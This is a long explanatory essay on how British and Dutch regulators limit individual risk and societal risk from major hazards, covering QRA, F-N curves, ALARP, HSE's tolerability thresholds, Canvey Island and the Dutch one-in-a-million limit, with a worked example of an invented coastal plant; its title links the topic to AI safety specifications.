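# Individual risk and societal risk limits in the regulation of major hazards, and what they imply for AI safety specifications

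## What individual risk and societal risk measure

A major hazard is an installation, such as a chemical plant, a nuclear power station or a large fuel depot, where one short event could kill many people. These events are too rare at any single site for engineers to measure their frequency by counting, so they calculate it instead. Regulators judge the site partly by two results of these calculations, individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills one specified person, who may be real or hypothetical. Societal risk is the relation between the number of people killed in an accident and how often accidents of that size happen.

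Britain and the Netherlands limit both individual risk and societal risk. Some critics would drop one of the limits, and others would replace the pair with a single calculation of expected harm. The dispute now also bears on AI. A formal safety specification for an AI system states mathematically which outcomes, or which probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable, and its writers must decide which limits to include.

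In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, including those that chemical plants pose to their neighbours, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites. Provinces and municipalities in the Netherlands issue permits, but Dutch regulations prescribe the methods for calculating risk. RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, develops and manages these methods and their software.

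### From a broken pipe to a probability of death

Engineers call the calculation a quantitative risk analysis (QRA). According to RIVM's *Wat is een QRA?* (2018), an introduction for Dutch officials, the inputs include the relevant installations on the site, the accidents they could have, the measures that might stop those accidents, the locations of people and of anything that could ignite a leak, and the parameters of the physical models.

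A hypothetical plant on the coast stores a flammable liquid and a toxic gas. Twenty people live beside it, and another 200 live further away in the same direction.

Analysts start with failure rates. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) explains that they use records of how often components fail, and that they also have to allow for the reliability of the people who design, test, run and repair the plant. Suppose the records suggest that a pipe will spill flammable liquid once in 1,000 years, and that a vessel of toxic gas will burst once in 20,000 years.

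What happens after a failure depends partly on chance. Analysts map the possible outcomes in an event tree, a diagram that forks wherever more than one thing could happen and gives each branch a probability. RIVM's (2022) manual for transport routes has separate trees for flammable liquids, flammable gases and toxic liquids. For the spill, the fork that matters is whether it ignites. If one spill in ten catches fire, the plant has a fire once in 10,000 years.

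The outcome of a gas release depends mainly on the weather. One model estimates how much gas escapes and another estimates how it spreads downwind, which differs between a still night and a windy afternoon. HSE gives the example of a coastal site, where the wind may blow the gas out to sea. If the wind at the invented plant blows towards the houses a fifth of the time, a toxic cloud reaches them once in 100,000 years, and the other four-fifths of bursts kill nobody.

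Last, the analyst estimates exposure and harm, which requires knowing who is there, whether they are indoors, and what dose they would receive. For a toxic gas, a formula called a probit function converts the concentration and the length of exposure into a probability of death. Toxicologists derive these functions largely from animal data. Suppose the cloud gives everyone in its path a dose that kills half of them, and the heat of the fire reaches only the 20 nearest residents and kills two of them.

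| Accident | Yearly frequency | Deaths among the 20 nearest | Deaths among the 200 further away | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Toxic cloud | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The exact death counts here are a simplification. A real analysis would replace the single cloud with many, one for each combination of hole size, wind and time of day, each with its own frequency and death toll. The analysts would also choose cautious values where they were unsure, a practice that HSE calls a rule of conservatism.

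Risk measures usually count every death equally, whenever it occurs. Explosions and toxic releases mostly kill people at once, while radiation, except at very large doses, causes cancer in some of the people exposed decades later. HSE estimated that a death from radiation-induced cancer typically takes about 15 years of life and an accidental death about 35, and noted that one could therefore count the cancer death as 15/35, or about 0.43, of an accidental one. It accepted that counting them equally overstates the importance of deaths from radiation.

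### The risk to one person

To find the individual risk at some place, multiply the frequency of each accident by the probability that the accident kills a person who is there, then add up the products. Haugen and Rausand, in *How to measure Risk?*, give this as a sum over all types of accident:

IR = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …

Here λ is the yearly frequency of an accident and p is the probability of death at that place if the accident happens. The fire kills two of the 20 nearest residents, all of whom are equally likely to die, so p is 0.1. For the cloud, p is 0.5.

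- Nearest residents: 0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000015, or 1.5 in 100,000 a year.
- Residents further away: 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million a year.

(Strictly, a frequency is not a probability. For events this rare the two are so close that nobody in the field bothers with the difference.)

The sum has to include everything at the site that could kill the person. Nicholls and Smith (2020), consultants to the process industry, complain in *Confusion over Risk Criteria* that engineers often compare the result for a single accident with a limit meant for the total. An engineer who studied only the fire would report a risk of 1 in 100,000 for the nearest residents and miss a third of their total risk.

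Individual risk also depends on which people are included in the average. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding. The national average of one death in 20 million is not useful, because hardly anyone hang-glides; for the people who do, HSE puts the risk at 1 in 670 a year. Averaging can hide the risk at the plant in the same way. The average individual risk across all 220 residents is about 6 in a million, well under half the risk to the nearest 20. Including a town of 100,000 people whom neither accident can reach would bring the average close to zero.

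Regulators avoid the problem by calculating the risk for a hypothetical person. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), this is someone assumed to have a fixed relation to the hazard, for instance by living at a certain distance and keeping certain hours. A decree in the Staatsblad (2004), the Dutch official gazette, defined location-based risk as the yearly chance of death for a person who stays at one place without interruption and without protection, and a municipal text in the Gemeenteblad (2026) still uses nearly the same words. No actual resident lives like that, and a woman who works in another town for half the week carries about half the risk that the Dutch method assigns to her house. The advantage is that the Dutch number describes the place, regardless of who lives there. The two conventions give the same figures in the example because all 220 residents are assumed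 to be always at home and unprotected.

Once risk is assigned to places, analysts can map it by joining points of equal risk into contours around the plant, like height contours around a hill. The 1-in-100,000 contour of the invented plant runs somewhere between the two groups of houses. Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant (2011) point out in *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy* that the area one accident affects can differ considerably from the area inside a risk contour. In the example, 100 of the 110 people whom the cloud kills live outside the contour.

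Individual risk also leaves out the number of people who bear it. If a developer built 2,000 more homes among the 200, nobody's individual risk would change. *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook from Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of killing someone through a technical fault. The expected number of deaths is one every hundred years with 1,000 such cars on the road and 100 a year with ten million, although the risk per car is the same.

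### The size of accidents

HSE first defined societal risk much more broadly than the number of deaths. In 1992 it wanted to include the cost of the emergency, the lost plant and land, and the shock to social and political life, each multiplied by its probability, in a total it called detriment. It then conceded that there was no agreed way to value these things. Regulators quantify societal risk in a simpler sense, as the probability that an accident will kill a given number of people.

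The usual way to show societal risk is an F-N curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve plots F, the combined yearly frequency of all accidents that kill N *or more* people.

| N | Accidents that kill N or more | F (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | fire and cloud | 0.00011 |
| 3 to 110 | cloud | 0.00001 |
| 111 and above | none | 0 |

On a graph, this is a staircase with two steps. Both axes are logarithmic so that accidents that differ by factors of a hundred or a thousand fit on one page. The middle of the curve is easy to misread. F(50) is 0.00001 even though no accident at this plant kills exactly 50 people, because F(50) includes the cloud, which kills more than 50. Such a curve can only stay level or fall as N grows.

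Dutch practice leaves out small accidents. The text in the Gemeenteblad defines societal risk (*groepsrisico*, or group risk) as the yearly chance that at least ten people die. On a Dutch graph the fire would not appear, and the plant would have a flat line at 0.00001 from 10 deaths to 110. To limit societal risk, regulators can draw a line on the same graph and ask that the curve stay below it.

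### Expected deaths

A third quantity ties the other two together. Expected deaths are the average number of deaths a year, over a period long enough for the averages to settle. The direct way to calculate them is accident by accident: 0.0001 × 2 for the fire plus 0.00001 × 110 for the cloud, which makes 0.0013 a year, or one death every 770 years or so. (Since the deaths would come two or 110 at a time, nobody would ever observe anything like one death every 770 years.)

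The expected number of deaths can also be calculated from individual risk. Haugen and Rausand multiply the individual risk at each place by the number of people there and add the results. For the plant, this again gives (20 × 0.000015) + (200 × 0.000005) = 0.0003 + 0.001 = 0.0013.

The F-N curve gives the same answer. Summing F(N) over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives two values of 0.00011 and 108 values of 0.00001, or 0.00022 + 0.00108 = 0.0013. This works because each accident's frequency enters the sum once for each person it kills. The cloud, for example, kills 110 people, so its frequency is counted in every value from F(1) to F(110). TU Delft's *Risk Curve* states the general result that expected deaths equal the area under the F-N curve. It also gives the example of a system with a 1-in-100 chance a year of killing ten people and a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100, which has 0.2 expected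 deaths a year, half from each accident.

Individual risk summed over everyone exposed equals the area under the F-N curve, because both give the expected number of deaths per year. Otherwise, neither measure determines the other, as two changes to the plant show.

Suppose first that the residents ran the same individual risks, but from accidents that each killed only one person. F(1) would then be 0.0013 and F(2) would be zero. Expected deaths would also be the same as before, but there would be no chance of a disaster. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that an expected value doesn't show whether it comes from many small accidents or a few large ones.

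Suppose instead that the fire at the original plant always kills the same two people, because their house stands next to the pipe. The accidents are as large and as frequent as before, so the F-N curve, which does not show who dies, stays the same, and expected deaths remain 0.0013. But the individual risk of those two people rises to 1.05 in 10,000, seven times what it was, while that of their 18 neighbours falls to 5 in a million.

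The term "societal risk" can mislead because the literature uses it in two senses. Haugen and Rausand define it as frequency times magnitude, and Nicholls and Smith likewise express it as a single figure, deaths multiplied by frequency. That figure is expected deaths, which engineers often call "potential loss of life". An F-N curve instead displays societal risk as the whole relation between the size of accidents and their frequency. As the plant with one death at a time shows, one cannot recover that relation from expected deaths.

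### Tolerable risk and ALARP

Once a risk has been calculated, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Britain's approach to that decision began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. After the inquiry, its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988, revised the document in 1992, and extended the scheme to all risks from work in 2001.

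The scheme divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out a risk in the *unacceptable* region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce it or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A risk in the *broadly acceptable* region is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. The *tolerable* region lies between the two. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, are confident that someone is controlling it properly, and still want it reduced.

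HSE uses both individual risk and what it calls societal concerns to decide which region an activity falls in. For individual risk to members of the public, the tolerable region lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year, so by that measure all 220 residents in the invented plant example are within it. HSE describes such figures as guidelines to be read with common sense.

In the tolerable region the operator has a continuing duty to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regions do not come from statute, and Nicholls and Smith stress that tolerability was introduced later, through guidance. In practice, an operator must pay for a safety measure even if it costs more than it is worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate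 to the risk it removes. How much operators are expected to spend also depends on the level of risk. Just below the unacceptable region, HSE expects them to spend up to the point of gross disproportion, while towards the bottom of the tolerable region it may not be worth spending anything.

Suppose a thicker gas vessel would burst half as often, preventing 0.00055 deaths a year, or 0.0165 over a working life of 30 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million (an assumption for this calculation), the safety gain is worth £33,000. An operator would find it hard to justify refusing the thicker vessel at £50,000, although that is more than the gain. At £5 million, about 150 times the gain, refusal would be easy to defend. Deciding where between those prices the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the gain is a matter of judgement.

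The scheme is still in force. HSE (2025) has moved the 2001 document to the National Archives and is turning the framework into web pages, but does not intend to change its principles. It is also reviewing the ALARP guidelines for its inspectors. ONR describes tolerability of risk as central to its own framework, and the UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025) sets out principles for applying ALARP in the nuclear industry.

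The cost-benefit calculation for the thicker vessel does not use individual risk. Nicholls and Smith make this point about ALARP decisions generally. A cost-benefit comparison needs the total number of deaths that a measure would prevent among everyone at risk, and the result is the same whether those deaths would occur among two people in one house or among 220 people.

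## The case for limiting the risk to the most exposed person

In one version of the invented plant, the fire always kills the same two people, because their house stands next to the pipe. Each has a yearly risk of death of 1.05 in 10,000. Moving them away would prevent 0.00021 deaths a year, or 0.0063 over 30 years, which at £2 million per death is worth £12,600. If a new house costs £300,000, about 24 times as much, the operator has a good argument that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Supporters of an individual limit think that the two people have a claim to protection anyway, and that benefits to others cannot cancel it.

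HSE calls a rule built on such claims an equity-based criterion. Its premise is that "all individuals have unconditional rights to certain levels of protection", and in practice it usually sets a maximum risk for everyone, whatever the benefits of exceeding it. In Britain that maximum is the top of the tolerable region, 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. The two residents' risk is just above this limit, so the price of the new house cannot justify leaving them exposed to it.

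HSE describes two other "pure" criteria that regulators use, alone or in combination. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it prevents, as in the calculation above. HSE objects that this puts no upper bound on anyone's risk. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances. HSE points out that this would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. HSE's own framework combines all three criteria. The equity-based criterion applies in the unacceptable region, the utility-based criterion predominates below it, and technology-based standards supplement both.

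### Who bears the risk and who benefits

The equity argument rests in large part on how industrial projects distribute risks and benefits. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers people living nearby and benefits people further away. A cost-benefit calculation adds up the effects on both groups, so the project passes if the gains to the distant group are large enough, however high the risk to the people near the dam. TU Delft's engineering textbook classes the individual limit under distributive justice because it prevents disproportionate risks to particular people, which a limit on the total risk cannot do.

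Consent matters too. A rock climber accepts a high risk for the pleasure of climbing and can stop at any time, while the neighbours of a chemical plant may have had no say. In *Gezondheid en veiligheid in de Omgevingswet*, a review of Dutch environmental standards, Roels, Verweij and colleagues (2014) include whether people chose the risk and whether benefits and burdens are fairly divided among the moral dimensions of disputed risks such as drilling for shale gas.

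The state's duties also support limiting individual risk. The Dutch constitution makes the government responsible for promoting public health. In *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), the Health Council of the Netherlands interprets this as a duty to protect individuals as well as the population as a whole, including against dangers from which citizens cannot protect themselves. A government that considered only the national death toll would neglect its duty to individuals.

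This argument does not determine how high the limit should be. Someone who accepts all of it could still defend a limit of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

### How HSE arrived at its numbers

HSE based its limits on the risks people already live with. John Rimington, then its director general, chaired the working group behind the 1992 document on nuclear power. Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003), in *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection*, explain that the limits came from observing how people instinctively react to different levels of risk, even though they don't understand the quantities.

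HSE began with workers, and took the risk of fatal cancer to be 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert, a unit of radiation dose. Workers exposed to radiation at nuclear installations received between 1 and 5 millisieverts a year on average, which corresponds to a yearly risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. The upper figure was about the average in heavy industries such as metal manufacturing. A very small number of workers received close to 15 millisieverts, which corresponds to a risk of 7.5 in 10,000. HSE compared this group with offshore oil workers, miners at the coalface and roofers.

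The statistics had gaps, but HSE concluded that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced higher risks. HSE therefore made 1 in 1,000 a year the limit for any large group of workers over any large part of a working life.

HSE thought the maximum risk for a neighbour of a hazardous plant clearly had to be at least ten times lower than for a worker, which gave a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. Workers know about the risks they run and have some choice about them, whereas the public has no choice and includes people especially susceptible to harm. Rimington and colleagues add that workers have training and benefit directly from the job. These are good reasons for a lower limit, but they do not explain why it should be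 ten times lower rather than five or fifty. HSE also supported the figure by noting that it happened to equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.

Michael Barnes QC suggested 1 in 100,000 as the limit of acceptable risk to any member of the public when he examined the proposal for a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point in a public inquiry. HSE read this as a condition for that one proposal. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large plant in any industry, and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that a new station could broadly achieve it. The benchmark therefore depends partly on what engineers can achieve, as a technology-based criterion does.

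For the bottom of the scale, HSE wanted a risk so small that it would be unreasonable to ask for further spending to reduce it. It chose 1 in a million a year, which was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home and a hundredth of the risk of dying on the roads. It wrote that such a risk "does not worry us or cause us to alter our ordinary behaviour". HSE later added that the background risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra 1 in a million raises it by about 0.01%.

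### The Dutch one in a million

The Dutch limit for houses near a hazardous site is also 1 in a million a year, but this is the most that the law allows, whereas in Britain it is the level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, warns that the same number does not necessarily mean the same thing in the two countries, although he found the resulting land use and levels of risk very similar.

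The figure of 1 in a million has a rather accidental history. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch policy for industrial and flood risks, cites earlier research that traced it to a cancer study. Its two researchers needed a figure for "negligible risk" and proposed 1 in 10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency later chose 1 in a million, which spread through American health and safety rules and then abroad. Jongejan also notes that this limit is roughly 1% of the death rate in the age group least likely to die. A healthy child living exactly at the limit therefore has a yearly risk of death about 1% higher than other children.

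A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences developed a more systematic method, which TU Delft sets out in its textbook. It starts from the yearly risk that young men run of dying in traffic, about 1 in 10,000, and multiplies it by a policy factor β that depends on how voluntary the activity is and what benefit it brings:

individual risk < β × 1/10,000

| Activity | Voluntary? | Benefit | β | Resulting limit |
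|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | yes | direct | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | yes | direct | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Driving a car | neutral | direct | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Living with a flood risk | no | some | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Living near a factory or LPG station | no | none | 0.01 | 1 in a million |

The last row reproduces the Dutch limit for hazardous sites. Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to set a requirement for the structure. If a flood kills one in ten people in the area, and nobody may face an annual risk of death above 1 in 100,000, the area may flood at most once in 10,000 years.

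The derivation is less independent of existing practice than it looks, because its inventors assumed that accident statistics show what risks society has decided to accept after weighing costs and benefits. Each value of β is a typical risk divided by 1 in 10,000, so a society that had tolerated more dangerous factories would have a larger β for their neighbours. The values reflect the fact that people put up with less risk when they have not chosen it, but they do not show that a factory's neighbour is entitled to exactly 10,000 times more safety than a climber.

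According to Jongejan, the Dutch government originally decided how strict its limits should be by weighing the benefits of reducing risk against the costs, which fell mainly on the state. I think a supporter can still defend the idea of an unconditional right, even though costs helped determine the limits. A country can consider its budget when it sets a minimum pension and still owe that pension to every citizen afterwards, including those who are expensive to reach.

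### Why a limit on the average will not do

All these limits apply to individual people. Barnes had also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for the *average* risk to workers at a plant, but HSE declined to use it as a standard of tolerability. The average depends on whom the operator counts as a worker, such as temporary staff, contractors or people who never go near the radiation. If 100 workers each run a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, their average is five times Barnes's limit. If the operator also counts 400 office staff who run almost no risk, the average falls to about 1 in 5,000, although nobody is any safer. HSE thought the figure might still be useful to managers as a check.

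The hang-gliding statistic fails in the same way, but hang-gliders choose their sport, so domestic gas is a more troubling case. HSE calculated that fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed 1 person in 1.51 million a year between 1994/5 and 1998/9, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain. That is below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. Yet some of the incidents happened because unscrupulous landlords avoided the cost of simple safety checks on heating systems, and the tenants they endangered were often young. If, for illustration, half of the deaths fell on the 1% of people who lived in such homes, their risk would be about 1 in 30,000 a year, 50 times the average.

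HSE took enforcement action against landlords and publicised the need for annual checks, even though the average risk was low. But the case is better evidence against relying on averages than for setting a numerical limit, because even a tenant with a risk of 1 in 30,000 would be well within the limit of 1 in 10,000. The problem was that a landlord had skipped a cheap precaution, and ALARP addresses that more directly than a maximum risk does.

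### Does the hypothetical person exaggerate the risk?

Regulators have to decide who the most exposed person is before they can protect that person. British nuclear inspectors imagine someone "so situated as to be at greatest risk", and the Dutch method assumes a person who never leaves home or takes shelter. HSE reports the objection that such rules can force regulators to base decisions on worst cases that hardly resemble reality, so that they overestimate risks, alarm the public and achieve small benefits at disproportionate cost.

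The size of the exaggeration is hard to establish, because there are also errors in the opposite direction. In 1992 HSE put the accident risk to the most exposed hypothetical person near a nuclear station at about 1 in a million a year, if the station only just met the original design principles. The calculation ignored the time that real people spend elsewhere and emergency measures such as evacuation, which would lower the risk, but it also left out some hard-to-predict causes of accidents, which would raise it. HSE judged that a real neighbour's risk from accidents should be rather less than 1 in a million. Once it added the risk from normal operation, however, it thought that the total for a handful of neighbours might be slightly above the benchmark of 1 in 100,000.

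Dutch experience also suggests that a risk calculation can make a cautious assumption about the person and still not be cautious overall. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) write in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* that the Dutch method is meant to be conservative, but that past choices in it have not always been conservative.

A better defence of the hypothetical person is that residents change. If the limit applied to actual people, a plant could break it merely because a commuter sold her house to someone who is always at home. Regulators could assume a more typical person, but they would then have to reconsider the numerical limit too, since 1 in a million for someone home half the time allows twice as much risk at that address.

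### Limits that operators seldom reach

HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. All three risks are less than a tenth of the limit for workers. HSE says this is because it derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and because a hazard that puts individuals at such high risk usually also causes public concern, which then determines whether the risk is acceptable.

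However, these figures are averages for whole industries, so they have the same fault that HSE found in Barnes's proposal. The construction figure includes people who never climb onto a roof, and HSE had earlier put the risk to many roofers at around 1 in 1,000.

Jongejan shows that even a utilitarian, who judges a policy by its effect on everyone's total welfare and recognises no separate rights, could want limits on individual risk. Suppose the distress a risk causes grows with the square of the risk. Two people who each bear 100 units of risk then suffer 2 × 100², or 20,000, units of distress in total, while 200 people who bear one unit each suffer only 200. Expected deaths are the same in both cases, but spreading the risk reduces the distress a hundredfold. A limit on individual risk would be a practical way to prevent the worst concentrations of risk.

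This justification works only if high concentrations of risk would otherwise occur, and Jongejan reports disagreement about whether they would. Some argue that industrial and workplace standards already keep the risk to bystanders extremely low, while others expect it would rise sharply without a limit. The British figures cannot show who is right, because operators design their plants with the limits in mind. Rimington and colleagues say that Britain does not use its limits for precise control and relies on ALARP to reduce risks. On that account, the limit is a backstop for cases where ALARP would leave somebody, like the two people beside the pipe, at very high risk because protection is expensive.

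The Dutch limit is 100 times stricter than the British maximum for the public. TU Delft calculates that a person who lived permanently at the Dutch limit would lose only about a day of life expectancy, compared with 117 days at the British maximum of 1 in 10,000. Uijt de Haag and colleagues note that moving the risk contour by a few metres can make an acceptable situation unacceptable. *Nuchter omgaan met risico's* (roughly, "dealing soberly with risks"), a report for RIVM by de Hollander and Hanemaaijer (2003), suggested letting the accepted risk differ between situations, depending on how citizens perceive it and what it costs to reduce. This would save money where protection is expensive, but a household's protection would then depend on what that protection cost, which the equity argument was supposed to rule out.

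### The number of people at risk

A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people bear the risk. The two residents beside the pipe, whose risk is over the British limit, account for 0.00021 expected deaths a year. A different plant might expose 10,000 people to an annual risk of 9 in 100,000 each. Each person's risk would be within the limit, yet the plant would kill an average of 0.9 people a year, more than 4,000 times as many.

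Supporters of the equity argument can accept this. Each person's claim is separate, and the two residents' claim is no weaker because another plant has more neighbours. But supporters then need another rule to limit the total risk. HSE acknowledges that the total may be unacceptable even when each person's risk is small. The Health Council of the Netherlands describes how many people or organisations can each take a risk that seems reasonable on its own, while the combined risk becomes intolerable.

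ALARP partly fills the gap because its cost-benefit comparisons include everyone at risk, but it sets no maximum for the number of people one accident may kill.

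## The case for limiting accidents that kill many people

At the invented plant, the toxic cloud adds only 5 in a million to the yearly risk of death for each person it can reach, which is well within the British limit for the public. But if the vessel burst while the wind was blowing towards the houses, 110 people would die. Supporters of a societal limit think such an accident harms the country as well as its victims, and that regulators should restrict how often it can happen even where each person's risk is low.

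### Why many deaths at once are a special concern

HSE illustrated the argument in 1992 with Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear power station where a reactor exploded in 1986. The accident killed some people, exposed others to fallout, disrupted life nearby, cost the country a source of electricity, and frightened people at home and abroad. HSE thought such consequences partly explain why people take one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths. This describes public attitudes but doesn't show that they are right. The disruption is easier to defend as a reason for taking such accidents more seriously, because an evacuated town is a loss however people feel about the deaths.

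A large accident also raises what HSE called "questions of responsibility for safety and public accountability". Governments choose major industrial risks on other people's behalf, and after a disaster the public will want to know why officials allowed the plant to operate. According to HSE, the possible effects of a nuclear accident include lost confidence in the government and demands to end every use of nuclear technology. HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* includes accidents with many deaths among the events that "could provoke a socio-political response".

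An accident at a site could kill many people even if no one person faces much risk. HSE gives the example of a supermarket on land where a resident would have a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. A customer who shops there for two hours a week is present about 1.2% of the time, so her risk from the site is about 1 in 8 million, close to her chance of being killed by lightning. Even a full-time cashier's risk would be about 2 in a million. An individual limit at the British level would not stop anyone building the supermarket, yet an accident during opening hours could kill hundreds of people. In its planning advice, HSE therefore treated a shop with 100 people at peak times as equivalent to ten houses.

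HSE had hoped to use a broader measure, called detriment, that would have covered all these harms and included a supplement for the public's extra aversion to multiple deaths. Without it, HSE asked decision-makers to bear the other consequences in mind when they looked at the number of deaths.

The number of deaths is an imperfect guide to those other consequences. HSE's list of disasters shows no immediate deaths from the 1976 release of dioxin from a chemical plant at Seveso, Italy, but the authorities evacuated a suburb and took several years to decontaminate the area. The accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, killed nobody at the time but wrecked the reactor. An F-N curve of immediate deaths would leave out both accidents. People who support a societal limit mainly because disasters disrupt society therefore have reason to want limits on evacuations and contaminated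 land as well.

### Canvey Island and the Thames Barrier

HSE thought that hardly any benefit would persuade a country to accept a disaster that was certain to happen, so it had to decide how unlikely a disaster must be for the risk to be acceptable. It looked at risks that Britain already lived with, as it had done for individual risk.

Its main comparison was Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people live close to a group of petrochemical installations. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering reference work, says the study of Canvey began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery in the area. The Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority assessed the hazards for HSE, which published reports in 1978 and 1981. After the work led to safety improvements, HSE estimated the chance of an accident with more than 1,500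 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

The other main comparison was the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods. The Greater London Council had required the yearly chance of a tide too large for the barrier to be less than 1 in 1,000. By coincidence, 1 in 1,000 was also the estimated yearly chance that an aircraft crash in Britain would kill 500 or more people.

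HSE inferred a rough rule from these cases. Where the country has little choice but to accept the risk of a major disaster, the yearly probability of that disaster should be below 1 in 1,000 and, if possible, below 1 in 5,000. Society might reasonably demand a lower risk where there is more choice, as with nuclear power.

The cases are weaker evidence for this rule than they may seem. The council chose the figure for the barrier in advance, as a design requirement, while the ministers were deciding whether to tolerate installations that already existed. Engineers derived the figure for aircraft by scaling down from the very few crashes of that size worldwide, so nobody chose it. HSE also warned that some of its estimates might be up to ten times too high, and said the Canvey figure probably overstated the risk. If the real risk at Canvey was 1 in 50,000, a limit of 1 in 5,000 would allow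 a plant whose risk was calculated more accurately to be ten times as dangerous as the installations that ministers had called just tolerable.

### How 1,500 casualties became 50 deaths

In 1991 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised the Health and Safety Commission, needed a limit for ports and for the roads and railways that carry dangerous goods. It used the second Canvey report to decide what was just tolerable, and set the limit for a local community at a 1-in-5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 500 people.

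The committee counted only deaths, whereas HSE's Canvey figure of 1,500 casualties for the same frequency covered "deaths or serious injuries", according to a table in HSE's document. The two figures agree if about one casualty in three dies, although HSE's summary of the committee's work does not give a ratio.

The committee extended the limit to accidents of other sizes by drawing a line with slope 1 through its chosen point. Since 500 × 1/5,000 = 0.1, the line is 0.1/N. It drew a second line a thousand times lower, at 0.0001/N, and regarded risks below that line as negligible. According to DNV GL, a ship classification and consulting company that reviewed risk criteria across industries in 2015, the committee put a money value on the deaths and found that preventing them would be worth less than the cost of even a cursory risk study and a brief committee discussion. If a plant's F-N curve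 followed the lower line from 1 death to 1,000, the plant would cause about 0.00075 expected deaths a year. At the committee's value of £2 million per death, preventing all of them would be worth £1,500 a year.

HSE's present criterion, adopted in 2001, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE again based this on Canvey and noted that the committee had endorsed the Canvey limit. But the committee's own line allowed an accident with 50 deaths once in 500 years, so the new criterion is ten times stricter.

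| Source | Accident | Yearly frequency | Line at slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvey estimate after improvements | more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 5,000 | – |
| Advisory committee, 1991 | 500 deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 0.1/N |
| HSE, 2001 | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01/N |

HSE does not explain the change where it sets out the criterion, but there are two plausible reasons. One is that the 2001 criterion is meant particularly for cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, and HSE had already said in 1992 that society might demand more safety in such cases. The other is that Canvey was a whole industrial area, while the new criterion covers a single company's site. If an area contains ten similar sites, the limit for each has to be ten times stricter than the limit for the area. Whatever the reason, the figure of 50 deaths does not come directly from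 the Canvey study.

The invented plant easily meets the criterion. The toxic cloud is its only accident that would kill 50 or more people, and it is expected once in 100,000 years, a twentieth of the maximum frequency allowed.

### The origins of the Dutch line

The Netherlands first used probabilities to limit disasters when planning its flood defences. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government began basing dike heights on risk, and eventually limited the chance of water reaching the top of a dike to 1 in 10,000 a year.

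*Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the years 1970 to 1990, describes how this way of thinking spread to industry. In 1975 the Dutch were debating whether to let liquefied natural gas tankers into Rotterdam harbour, and some people predicted explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb. Officials and engineers wanted numbers to bring the argument under control. Explosions at Flixborough in England in 1974 and at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975 had also done far more damage than experts expected. The Dutch company DSM owned the Beek plant and part of the Flixborough plant. Land in the Netherlands was scarce, so factories and houses had to be close together.

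After the first Canvey report, consultants did a similar study of the industrial area around Rotterdam. The research organisation TNO then studied liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which the Netherlands was starting to use widely as a car fuel. In a 1983 report, TNO calculated the expected number of deaths, the risk to a person at a particular place, and the probability that an accident would kill a certain number of people. The last two measures later became the basis of the Dutch limits.

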